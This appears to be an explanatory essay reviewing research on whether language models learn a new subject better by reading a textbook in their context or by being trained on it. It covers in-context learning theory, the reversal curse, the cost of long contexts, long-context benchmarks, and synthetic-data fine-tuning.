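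When a reader suggested that in-context learning might approximate Bayesian learning, Byrnes replied that Bayesian inference can only do as well as its set of hypotheses allows, and that a wholly new science lies far outside a language model's set, however long the context.

A model can't select a task that had no probability in training, but *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) suggests that it may be able to assemble the task from parts it knows. Doubling, adding three and checking for odd numbers are all familiar, so a model that tried combinations of them could find the rule in the example. Whether this works for a textbook depends on how far the new field's concepts are combinations of old ones.

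### Old tasks with new labels

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to separate recognising a task from learning one. They gave models examples from 16 sets of classification problems, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. In one version they assigned the labels at random, so the examples showed only what sort of task it was. In another they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1, so the model had to learn from the examples what each symbol meant.

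With random labels, even a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model scored about ten points above chance after eight examples, but larger models and more examples helped little. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models did poorly and large ones improved steadily. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did as well with the symbols as with ordinary labels.

So large models do learn something from a prompt and don't merely recognise it, but what they learned here was modest. The prompt taught them that 1 meant "positive", but they had already learned in training what a positive review is. Pan and colleagues accept that a model may be mapping the symbols back to concepts it already has, which would make this an advanced form of recognition. A Kalamang word list likewise gives new names to familiar things.

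Recognising a familiar task can also interfere with learning a new one from the context. When researchers swapped the labels in the examples, so that favourable film reviews were marked "negative", small models often ignored the swap and labelled reviews as usual, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning is worse where they compete more.

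### From memorised tasks to a general method

A model trained on enough different tasks may learn a method that works for new ones instead of choosing among the tasks it has seen. Raventós, Paul and colleagues showed this with small transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task was a set of eight hidden coefficients. The prompt held up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers and their sum weighted by those coefficients, plus some noise, and the model had to predict the next sum.

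For this problem, the best predictions open to a learner that knows only its training tasks follow from Bayes' rule. The learner averages the tasks' coefficients, and gives each task a weight proportional to

e^(−S / 2σ²)

where S is the task's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. A task with an error of 1 therefore counts about 55 times as much as a task with an error of 3.

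Models trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like this learner and did badly on new tasks. Models trained on more tasks did better. The effect of further training depended on whether the number of tasks was above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Below the threshold, further training tied the models more closely to their training tasks, while above it, further training brought them closer to ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any coefficients.

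This is good evidence that reading can solve a problem absent from training, but the ability may be fragile. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a simpler learner trained on 16 tasks. Partway through training, it nearly recovered new tasks from their examples, but later its answers moved towards those for the nearest training task. Treating every prompt as one of the training tasks gives the best results in training, so longer training can weaken the more general ability.

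A general method for one family of problems also may not help with another. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer on examples from straight lines and from sine waves. Given a few points, it could identify the family and continue the curve well. But its predictions were erratic when the points came from the sum of a line and a wave, with both contributing substantially. It also failed on waves much faster or slower than those it was trained on.

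A textbook might present a new member of a family covered in the model's training, such as a fictional tax law, or an entirely new family. These results suggest that a model would handle the first but struggle with the second. However, they come from a model with 9.5 million parameters that was trained only on numbers and could not write out its reasoning. A current language model might recognize that the points look like a wave on a slope.

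The experiments also simplify what a prompt contains. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) points out that most theories of in-context learning assume a single task per prompt, although several tasks in one prompt can interfere with each other. A textbook contains hundreds of tasks, which could interfere in the same way.

### Gradient descent without changing the weights

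Johannes von Oswald and colleagues gave a more hopeful account in 2022. They showed that attention can imitate gradient descent, the method that adjusts weights in training. The simplest case is a learner that predicts y as w × x and starts with w = 0. If it takes one step of size η to reduce its squared error on the examples, the new value is

w = η × (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + …)

and its prediction for a new input x is

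w × x = η × [y₁(x₁ × x) + y₂(x₂ × x) + …]

A simplified attention head can compute the right-hand side. It compares the new input with each example's input and adds up the examples' outputs in proportion to the match. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.2, the sum is 0.2 × [2 × 3 + 4 × 6] = 6, which is correct. A trained w of 2 would give the same prediction, but here no weight in the network has changed.

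Zewe (2023) reports in *Solving a machine-learning mystery* that Ekin Akyürek and colleagues proved a transformer can hold a small linear model in its activations and train it while reading. They then examined a transformer trained for in-context learning and recovered the solution from its hidden layers.

A network can still learn while its weights are fixed, but in von Oswald's construction each layer carries out only about one step of gradient descent on a tiny model. A network with a hundred layers would therefore manage about a hundred steps in one pass. Pretraining takes far more steps and trains the whole network.

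### Byrnes's argument from fixed weights

Byrnes cites von Oswald's result and agrees that reading can imitate a small number of weight updates, but argues that a long course of learning requires too many for reading to imitate.

Byrnes imagines training a transformer to predict each move of another program as that program learns the video game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and have it play on as the other program would, which includes continuing to improve as that program did. An ideal learner that could search every possible computer program would eventually find the game player's learning algorithm and run it. A transformer can only arrive at the setting of its own weights that comes closest. It would then have to reproduce, in its activations alone, what the game player achieved by changing its weights millions of times.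 He argues that the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm ends up is to run that algorithm.

He applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate a person, Joe, as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate the learning process that changes him, or at least not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years building a new field.

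Some evidence counts against Byrnes's view. In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of other programs learning tasks, and reported that it then improved at new tasks without any change to its weights. Byrnes mentions the result but hesitates to take it at face value.

The argument from fixed weights is persuasive for a sealed data center that has to produce a century of science, the case Byrnes cares about most. It is weaker for a textbook, because a textbook already contains the results of the learning. A student of linear algebra doesn't repeat the work of the mathematicians who invented it, and may need far fewer changes than they did. But the student still needs some, and nobody knows whether the number is closer to a hundred or a million. Until someone measures it, the argument is a reason to expect the textbook experiment to fail, but it doesn't settle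 the question.

### Chain of thought, notes and memory

Chain of thought lets a model take as many steps as it likes. Byrnes says that replacing one pass through the network with 10,000 passes of written reasoning changes nothing in his argument, but that seems too hasty. With unlimited time and space to write, a model could in principle carry out any computation step by step, including the training of another network. So 10,000 passes are certainly more useful than one. The obstacle is practical, because adjusting billions of weights this way would be hopelessly slow.

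An agent, meaning a model that can use a computer, could write and run a training program. Byrnes accepts that something like this might work, but the learning would then come from the program changing the weights, which is the step he says is necessary.

Another of Byrnes's readers asked why it wouldn't be continual learning for an agent to record new facts in a database and look them up when it needs them. The database could eventually hold the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. Byrnes said he had no opinion on what to call this, but that it wasn't what he meant. He distinguishes information, which is used to keep track of what is going on, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about the world. A database stores information, so the knowledge still has to come from the model.

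Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, make a more precise version of this argument. Suppose a field has k basic concepts, and each question combines two of them. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. An agent has stored solutions for n pairs and answers those correctly. For the rest, it has to work from similar examples, and gets a fraction a of them right. Its overall accuracy is then at most

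n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

One hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs. If a is 60%, the agent needs stored solutions for three-quarters of the pairs, or about 3,700, to reach 90% accuracy. A model that trains on solved pairs may need far fewer if the concepts combine by a rule simple enough to learn.

Xu and colleagues say that their result depends entirely on a, the model's accuracy at combining new concepts from what is in its prompt. If a is already 90%, the model needs no stored solutions, and the theorem is no evidence against learning from the prompt. A good textbook would raise a by stating the rule as well as giving examples. The theorem therefore can't show that reading fails, but it does show the need to measure how well a model does on combinations that the book never works through.

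Xu and colleagues also stress that an agent's weights don't change, even after a thousand sessions, so without its notes it is as much a novice as it was at the start. This matters less if the agent always has its notes, but more if it has to recognise which note it needs.

### Facts that training stores in one direction

A model can often use the facts in a short text much better after reading it than after being trained on it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about people, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, each in 30 different wordings. For facts trained with the description first, the largest model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but gave the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts trained with the name first, it was right 50.0%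 of the time in the same order and 0.0% in reverse.

The same model reversed the statement 100% of the time when the statement was in the prompt instead, and even the version with 350 million parameters did so at least 96% of the time.

Training on a sentence that puts a description before a name makes the name more likely after the description, but doesn't necessarily make the description more likely after the name. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can start from either the name or the description, use attention to find the sentence, and retrieve the other.

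The problem also seems to affect facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what its training text contained. Important facts in a field usually appear in both orders somewhere in its literature, so a model trained on the whole literature would be less affected than one trained on a single book.

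Some training methods make models better at reversals, but the models may be storing the two directions of a fact as separate entries. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied such methods and found signs of this separate storage.

### Connecting two facts

Textbook readers also have to combine facts from different pages. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and three smaller models on pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the separate facts, but when they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance on questions such as where Russ's spouse was born.

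The four models did well if they could first write down that Russ's spouse was Hay. One of them, Llama 3 8B, could also answer some of the questions without writing this step if the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt. When the second fact was a real one from pretraining, such as who created a programming language, it was right about 20% of the time. Balesni and colleagues suspect that training stores "Hay" in one form as an answer and in another as the starting point for finding a further fact, so the model can't go directly from the first fact to the second.

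In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For some of these people, the training text also contained sentences that combined two facts. The best version correctly answered 76% of new two-step questions about those people. For everyone else, it got 82% of single facts right but only 1% of two-step questions. Another version got 97% of single facts right but still only 1% of two-step questions. The models had apparently learned to combine facts only for people whose facts were combined in the training text.

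Larger models have become better at combining facts without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions this way. The questions used real facts that language models had already learned, so some of those facts may have appeared together in training.

The problem still matters for models that reason before they answer. Chain of thought mostly solves it, but a model has to think of the first fact before it can write it down. That is easy in the question about Russ, which names him and asks about his spouse, but hard when a question gives no hint of which chapter applies.

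### The same documents, read and trained on

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. On Berglund and colleagues' reversals, the model scored near zero after fine-tuning and near the maximum when the material was in its prompt.

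Another experiment used 2,200 short articles about a small world of 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words for everything. A model might learn that gruds are abmes ("dogs are mammals") and that abmes are rony ("mammals are warm-blooded"). It then had to infer that gruds are rony, or reverse the first fact to infer that abmes include gruds. Models did better on both kinds of question when they read the articles in the prompt than when they were fine-tuned on them, even though the prompt held only about an eighth of the articles, since too many confused the model. But the advantage was smaller than with the celebrities. Fine-tuned models did better than chance on the reversals, probably because other facts about the same animals pointed to the answer.

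Reading helped very little on the hardest test, where the articles gave only the larger category that a category belonged to and the model had to infer everything else. A smaller version of Gemini did worse with reading than with fine-tuning on some questions. So reading is not always better, and its advantage depends on the model already being good at it.

Models can learn to make better use of what they stored in training. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash on similar articles, then rewarded it for reasoning its way to correct answers. On questions that combined two facts, it did almost as well as a model with all the articles in its prompt. The skill carried over to a second invented world that it had not practised on.

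Pure reversals remained much harder after training on the text than with the text in the prompt. When asked which free-diver swam with the Kraken, the model recalled one celebrity after another, and what each was known for, until it found a match. This can work with 120 names but would be a poor way to search a whole field.

### What each route is good for

For facts, reading works better than training when the right page is in the prompt. If nobody knows which page is needed, training works better, because a fact learned in training can affect the answer without anyone looking it up.

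Whether a model learns a procedure better from reading or from fine-tuning depends on the number of examples. Lampinen and colleagues invented an operation a little like differentiation. It turns 3x² into 5x⁴ by adding the exponent to the coefficient and two to the exponent. With a few worked examples, reading worked better than fine-tuning. Adding more examples to the prompt hardly changed the result, while fine-tuning kept improving with more examples. A textbook with four worked examples of a method may therefore be enough to get a model started, but hundreds of exercises are probably more useful as training data.

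Training has a clearer advantage for concepts, though the evidence is less direct. Xu and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues in which physics novices sorted problems by appearance, grouping those with inclined planes, while experts sorted them by principle, such as conservation of energy. A novice with the textbook open still has to recognise the principle behind a problem to know which chapter to read. Unfamiliar terms also make reading harder. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with made-up words, the model that had the facts in its prompt became much worse at reversing them. Only the names were new in that test, whereas a linear algebra textbook would introduce new words and new ideas at once.

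Fluency depends on practice, but a model loses whatever it gains from exercises in its prompt when the text is removed, because reading doesn't change its weights. Training, though, needs repetition to be of much use, and a textbook may state a definition only once. According to the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, models trained on two linked facts about an invented chatbot could not use them until researchers reworded each fact about 300 times.

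Reading and training can also be combined. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents and write out what followed from them, including the reversals, and then fine-tuned it on the results. This often worked better than reading alone. But the model can only write out conclusions it is able to draw while reading, so a model that couldn't follow the textbook would produce little worth training on.

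## What does it cost to keep a textbook in context, and is all of it used?

A model that reads a textbook in its prompt has to keep its activations for every page available while someone is asking about the book. A 400-page book with 500 words per page has 200,000 words, or about 267,000 tokens at 0.75 words per token. A mathematics textbook of the same length would probably need more, because equations split into many short tokens.

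### 87 gigabytes for one book

Each token has a key vector, which attention heads use to find it, and a value vector, which holds the information they take from it. Recomputing these for every new word would be very slow, so the program that runs the model stores them in a key-value cache. Suppose a fairly large model has 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads, and that each vector has 128 numbers of two bytes each. One token then takes

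2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. For 267,000 tokens, this comes to about 87 GB, which is more than the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100, a chip that many companies use to run models. The plain text of the book would take up little more than a megabyte.

A large cache also slows a chip's total output. According to *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is* (Morris, 2025), a small Llama model on one H100 can generate 10,000 tokens a second across all users if each has 1,000 tokens of context, but only 130 if each has 128,000. These figures exclude the initial reading of the text, when the model compares each token with every earlier one. The book requires about 36 billion of these comparisons per attention head, and a book twice as long would require four times as many.

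Newer attention designs make the cache smaller. The calculation above already assumes grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Without this sharing, a model with 64 query heads would need about 700 GB for the book. In sliding-window attention, some layers attend only to recent tokens. If 60 of the 80 layers kept just the last 4,096 tokens, the cache would shrink from 87 GB to about 23 GB. State-space models such as Mamba replace the growing cache with a fixed-size memory, so they have to discard detail as they process the text.

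These savings can make a model worse at using long texts, and learning a book well depends on being able to find any page again. *Cracks in the Foundation* compared 26 models with 7 billion parameters each and examined four minor design choices, including grouped-query and sliding-window attention. Each choice did little harm alone, but three or more together lowered performance on long texts by up to 47%. Tests on short texts didn't reveal the problem, so a developer could easily miss it.

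### What a question costs

*Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists a context window of one million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, so the book would fill about a quarter of either window. The thousand textbooks in Byrnes's story would need more than 250 such windows.

The price depends mostly on prompt caching, in which the company keeps the key-value cache between requests so that the model doesn't have to process the book again. Each token's activations depend on everything before it, so changing a word on page one would make the rest of the cache useless. For the same reason, the book has to come before the question in the prompt.

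The table applies late-2026 prices to 267,000 tokens. The prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, OpenAI's price list, and *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), which also gives Anthropic's charges for storing a cache for five minutes or an hour.

| Model | Read the book without caching | Read and store it | Reuse it for another question |
|---|---|---|---|
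| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.13 | $2.67 or $4.27 | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.07 | $1.33 or $2.13 | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.67 | $3.33 | $0.27 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.53 | $0.67 | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.03 | $0.03 | Under $0.01 |

Someone who asked Claude Fable 5.2 a hundred questions within an hour would pay about $213 for the book without caching and less than $10 with it. A 1,000-token answer costs 4 cents, nearly as much as reading the cached book once. OpenAI doubles its input and cache rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so ten extra pages would raise the cost of one uncached reading by GPT-6 Astra from $2.67 to about $5.47. These costs wouldn't stop a researcher from running Byrnes's experiment, but they might deter a company that served a different book to each of a million users.

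### Finding a page that uses other words

A model won't necessarily use all of a book that fits in its context window. Developers used to check this by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking the model about it. The test is too easy if the question repeats words from the sentence, because the model can find the sentence by matching those words.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed the matching words between the question and the hidden sentence. For example, the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4.1 answered 97% of such questions correctly in short texts, 80% at 32,000 tokens and 65% at 128,000, which is less than half the length of the textbook. Accuracy fell more steeply with length when the question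 needed another step, such as knowing that Dresden is in Saxony.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, but the test's design is very relevant to textbooks because the question about three cities shares few words with the chapter on eigenvectors.

### Newer models and longer texts

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. The tests covered basic skills (finding items, collecting scattered facts and tracing links in a network) and applied tasks, such as answering questions from documents and understanding code. Each score in the table is an average over all lengths up to the limit, with the longest texts counting most.

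| Model | Basic skills, up to 128K | Basic skills, up to 1M | Applied tasks, up to 128K | Applied tasks, up to 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 77 | 73 | 64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 79 | 66 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86 | 66 | 75 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82 | 57 | 65 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88 | 59 | 64 | 48 |

The overall score fell by an average of 24% across all 26 models when the limit rose from 128,000 tokens to a million. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by only 8.5%. Models that reason before answering mostly declined less than the others, but they also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause.

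Some of the largest drops come from cutting the text to fit the model's window, rather than from the model failing to read it. Huang and colleagues removed the middle of any text that was longer than the window. Claude Opus 4.5, whose window holds 200,000 tokens, scored 66 overall at 128,000 tokens but 54 at 256,000, where it received only part of the text.

GPT-5.2's score for finding items fell from 88 to 47 as the limit rose to a million tokens, and its score for finding the documents that answer a question fell from 75 to 31. But it scored 98, even with the longest texts included, on a test that Huang and colleagues call in-context learning, where the model has to label a new example after seeing a great many labelled ones in the prompt. Missing half of those examples does little harm, because the others show the same pattern. A textbook may define a term only once, so the scores for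 finding things are probably the better guide to how well a model would use it.

The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any that Huang and colleagues tested and probably handle long texts better. It is hard to guess how much better, since models that performed similarly at 128,000 tokens often differed at longer lengths.

### The middle of the book and its look-alikes

A model's accuracy also depends on where a fact is in the text. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. All three were least accurate when the sentence they needed was near the middle. A retrieval system can allow for this by putting its best passage last, as Lyu and colleagues did, but only one chapter of a textbook can come last. The effect may be larger or smaller in a text sixteen times as long.

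In the same tests, Jev correctly answered 93.5% of questions about documents of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but 74.5% of questions about documents of around 20,000 tokens. That comparison is weaker because the longer documents came with different questions, which may have been harder. Scores on CL-bench also fell as contexts got longer, but the same doubt applies there.

The surrounding text can lower accuracy as much as distance can. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the right passage in every prompt and added others, some picked at random and some that a search had returned as similar to the question. The similar passages lowered accuracy more, and the difference grew as more were added. Modarressi and colleagues found that even one irrelevant sentence containing the question's key word made their test harder.

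Accuracy on a textbook could well be lower than on a test text of the same length. Most long-context tests hide a sentence among unrelated passages, where it stands out. In a linear algebra book, nearly every page mentions matrices, and a dozen theorems begin with almost the same conditions, so the relevant passage resembles many others.

One remedy is to give the model less text. *UNREAL* describes a method that uses the model's own attention to choose passages. The method averages the key vectors in each passage, compares the result with the average query vector of the question, and keeps the passages that match best. On one set of tasks, models given only the selected passages did better than models given the full text, regardless of how many passages were selected. But a textbook's chapters depend on one another. A page about diagonalising a matrix is little use to a new reader without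 the earlier pages that define an eigenvector, and those pages may not resemble the question.

### Combining several chapters

A hard problem may need a definition from chapter 2, a theorem from chapter 5 and a method from chapter 9. GPT-4.1 found the hidden sentences 65% of the time at 128,000 tokens. A model that found each of the three passages at that rate would find all of them only 27% of the time (0.65³) if the searches were independent. They usually aren't, because the model may not know it needs the theorem until it has understood the definition.

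*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) measured the difference on a small scale. As the text grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57% on questions that need only one passage, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that combine facts from different passages. With 200 questions in each set, chance could explain part of the smaller drop but not the larger one. The added text was only a few pages, while the model's window holds about a million tokens. Scoring required an exact match, so some correct answers that were worded differently may have been marked wrong.

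Researchers disagree about whether the main difficulty is finding the relevant passages or using them. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) concludes that it is finding them. It extends Modarressi and colleagues' test to a million characters, a little less than the length of the textbook, and requires models to cite the sentences their answers rest on. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) concludes that a long context hurts performance even when the model has found everything it needs. Both can be right, since a model that searches badly may also reason badly with a full context window. The difference matters a lot to someone with a textbook, because better search would fix the first problem, but the second would remain unless the model copied out the relevant passages and worked from those alone.

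Models also make up more answers when given longer texts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the median model lost 10.4 points of accuracy at the longer length. Some questions were about things that weren't in the documents. The share of these for which Llama 3.3 70B made up an answer rose from 42% at the shorter length to 54% at the longer one, and for GLM 4.5 Air it rose from 3% to 12%. Such a model might well invent a theorem if a student asked for one that isn't in the textbook.

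### When the book contradicts the weights

A textbook may also contradict what the model learned in training. Experiments on such conflicts have produced very different results, which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in a passage, and models still gave the answer they had learned in training 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages that argued for the false answer, and models followed the passage 96% of the time. A third group supplied 50 to 100 passages instead of one, and models gave the memorised answer less than 4% of the time.

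The quality and amount of the evidence seem to explain most of the difference. A textbook has hundreds of fluent pages that agree with one another, so a model should usually follow it. But a model can also rely too much on what is in its context. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89% to 34% if the prompt contained a plausible false passage.

Whether a model uses a fact from its context also depends on the kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are least likely to adopt the context's version of facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that this predicts their resistance better than how well known a fact is. Definitions and theorems hardly change, which is another reason to expect a model to follow the textbook.

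But following a book takes more than repeating its answer. *Task Matters* (2025) found that every model did worse when it had to contradict what it had learned, except on tasks that needed no knowledge. A model might quote a book's unusual definition correctly and still go back to using the ordinary one halfway through a proof. Some attention heads favour the prompt and others favour memory, but there is no simple way to use this difference to prevent such errors. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that heads can swap roles when the conflict between prompt and memory changes only slightly.

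### How a filtered model might read

None of these experiments used a model trained without the book's subject, so we can only infer how such a model would use the book. It would have no competing answers in its weights, so it should follow an unfamiliar book more readily than an otherwise identical model trained on the subject. If the book changed a rule of linear algebra, for example, only the model trained on the subject would have to override the original rule.

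But the filtered model would probably be worse at finding the relevant parts of the book. In Modarressi and colleagues' test, the model has to link the opera house to Dresden using what it learned in training, because the text doesn't give that link. An unfiltered model can connect a question about a population's final distribution to the chapter on eigenvectors in the same way. A filtered model would have to find that connection in the book first, which turns one search into two, and models lose the most accuracy on such two-step questions as the context gets longer. *NanoKnow* found a small advantage for passages about familiar facts, which also suggests that the filtered model would do worse.

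The textbook would still conflict in places with what the filtered model learned in training. Linear algebra borrows everyday words such as "rank", "kernel", "basis" and "range", and the filtered model would have learned their ordinary meanings from billions of sentences. The twin has learned both meanings and when to use each, but the filtered model would have to weigh one definition of "rank", perhaps 200 pages back, against everything else it had read about the word.

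## Does training on a textbook work better than reading it?

Language models usually answer factual questions better with the textbook in context than after training on it, unless the training involves much more than reading the book through. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compares the options to students who sit an exam on a subject new to them. One has the textbook only during the exam, while another studied it beforehand but can't bring it. A model that had learned the textbook in training would, however, not need a large cache for it or have to find the right page among hundreds of similar ones.

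### Why one copy of the book teaches little

Ovadia and colleagues tested three models on American news from August to November 2023, which was too recent to be in their training data. They used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles about the events. They either fine-tuned the models on these articles or let the models search them while answering.

| Model | No help | Fine-tuned on the articles | Fine-tuned with ten paraphrases | Retrieval |
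|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |

Training on the articles alone helped two of the models slightly but lowered Llama 2's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding paraphrases of each passage helped all three models, and accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases. But retrieval gave much higher accuracy. Fine-tuning even lowered Mistral's accuracy with retrieval, from 87.5% for the original model to 81% and 83% for the fine-tuned versions.

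The news test favours retrieval, because GPT-4 wrote each question from one passage and the search only had to find that passage. On existing exam questions in subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, retrieval usually still scored higher than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. Mistral's anatomy score, for example, was 56% with neither method, 57% after fine-tuning and 68% with retrieval.

The main problem with training on a single book is that it states most things once, in one wording. A textbook may define the rank of a matrix in a single sentence, but the exam will ask about rank in other words. It may perhaps give the definition and ask for the term, which the reversal curse makes especially hard. In an extreme case reported in *Cartridges*, a small add-on memory trained to predict the text of financial reports word by word could reproduce them almost perfectly, but did badly on other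 kinds of question about them.

Models trained on filtered data regained the withheld skills from surprisingly little text, but they had already learned most of what those skills required. A model has not already partly learned the facts in a new book.

### Turning one book into a library

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, happen to use linear algebra to explain the problem. Models learn the subject easily in ordinary training because the web has lecture notes, forum discussions and computer programs about it as well as textbooks. A new area of mathematics with only a few textbooks has none of this, so Yang and colleagues have a language model write it. Their method, EntiGraph, has four steps:

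1. A model reads a document and lists its entities, which can be people, places or concepts. For a linear algebra textbook, these might include "vector" and "linear space".
2. A program picks two or three entities from the list.
3. With the document in its prompt, the model writes about how those entities are related. The program repeats this for many combinations.
4. A second model trains on all the resulting text by ordinary next-token prediction, along with some general text to limit forgetting.

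A document with n entities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 50 entities give 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. A short text can therefore produce a lot of training material, with each piece about a different combination of entities.

Yang and colleagues took 265 articles and stories, totaling 1.3 million tokens, from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. They used GPT-4 to generate 455 million tokens from these, 350 times as many. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the generated text and asked it 4,609 questions about the originals, each with four answer choices.

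| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| After training on the generated text | 56.2% | 62.6% |

Training added 16.7 points, 80% of the 20.9 points that retrieval added. Combining the two did slightly better than retrieval alone. Training on the original texts left the model worse than before, and training on repeated paraphrases of whole documents helped much less than EntiGraph.

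Training on rewritten versions of a book can teach a language model things that training on the book itself doesn't. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model in which training memorises only the links that a text states. If the book relates A to B on page 10 and B to C on page 200, a language model trained on it learns those two links but not the one from A to C. A language model that rewrites the book with the original in context can work out the third link and state it. Accuracy should then level off once the generated text contains every link that follows from the book, and a formula based on this fits the measured scores closely.

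This could help with the two-step questions that Balesni and colleagues' models failed, because the writer combines the facts before the exam. But it works only for combinations that the writer includes and gets right.

The 80% figure is partly due to how poorly an 8-billion-parameter model uses the text in its prompt. The search found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, yet the model answered only 60.4% correctly. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the whole article in its prompt. Training would have had to match a much higher score if the smaller model had used the retrieved text better.

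### Overtaking retrieval

Generating more text doesn't necessarily close the rest of the gap. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four existing ways of generating text from the QuALITY documents, with up to 700 million tokens. The gains flattened out, and every method performed worse than retrieval.

Training beat retrieval when half the data was rewritten documents and half was questions with explained answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0% without the documents, a little under two points above retrieval, or 2.6% in relative terms. Writing each document to help answer a particular question raised the relative lead to 4.4%. Across three tests covering stories, medical records and financial reports, the trained models beat retrieval in five of six comparisons. When they also used retrieval, they did 9.1% better than ordinary models with retrieval, so training and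 reading complemented each other.

Han and colleagues suspected that a model learns facts mainly from the documents and learns how to recall and use them from the questions. To test this, they mixed the QuALITY documents with questions about unrelated medical records. The medical questions still made training on the documents more effective, though questions about the documents worked better.

Han and colleagues estimate that larger models need less generated text to match retrieval. A 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times as many tokens as the source, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model would need 813 times as many. For a 267,000-token textbook, that would be about 27 million and 217 million tokens. Both estimates extrapolate from runs that used at most about 50 times as many tokens as the source, so they are rough, especially the one for the smaller model.

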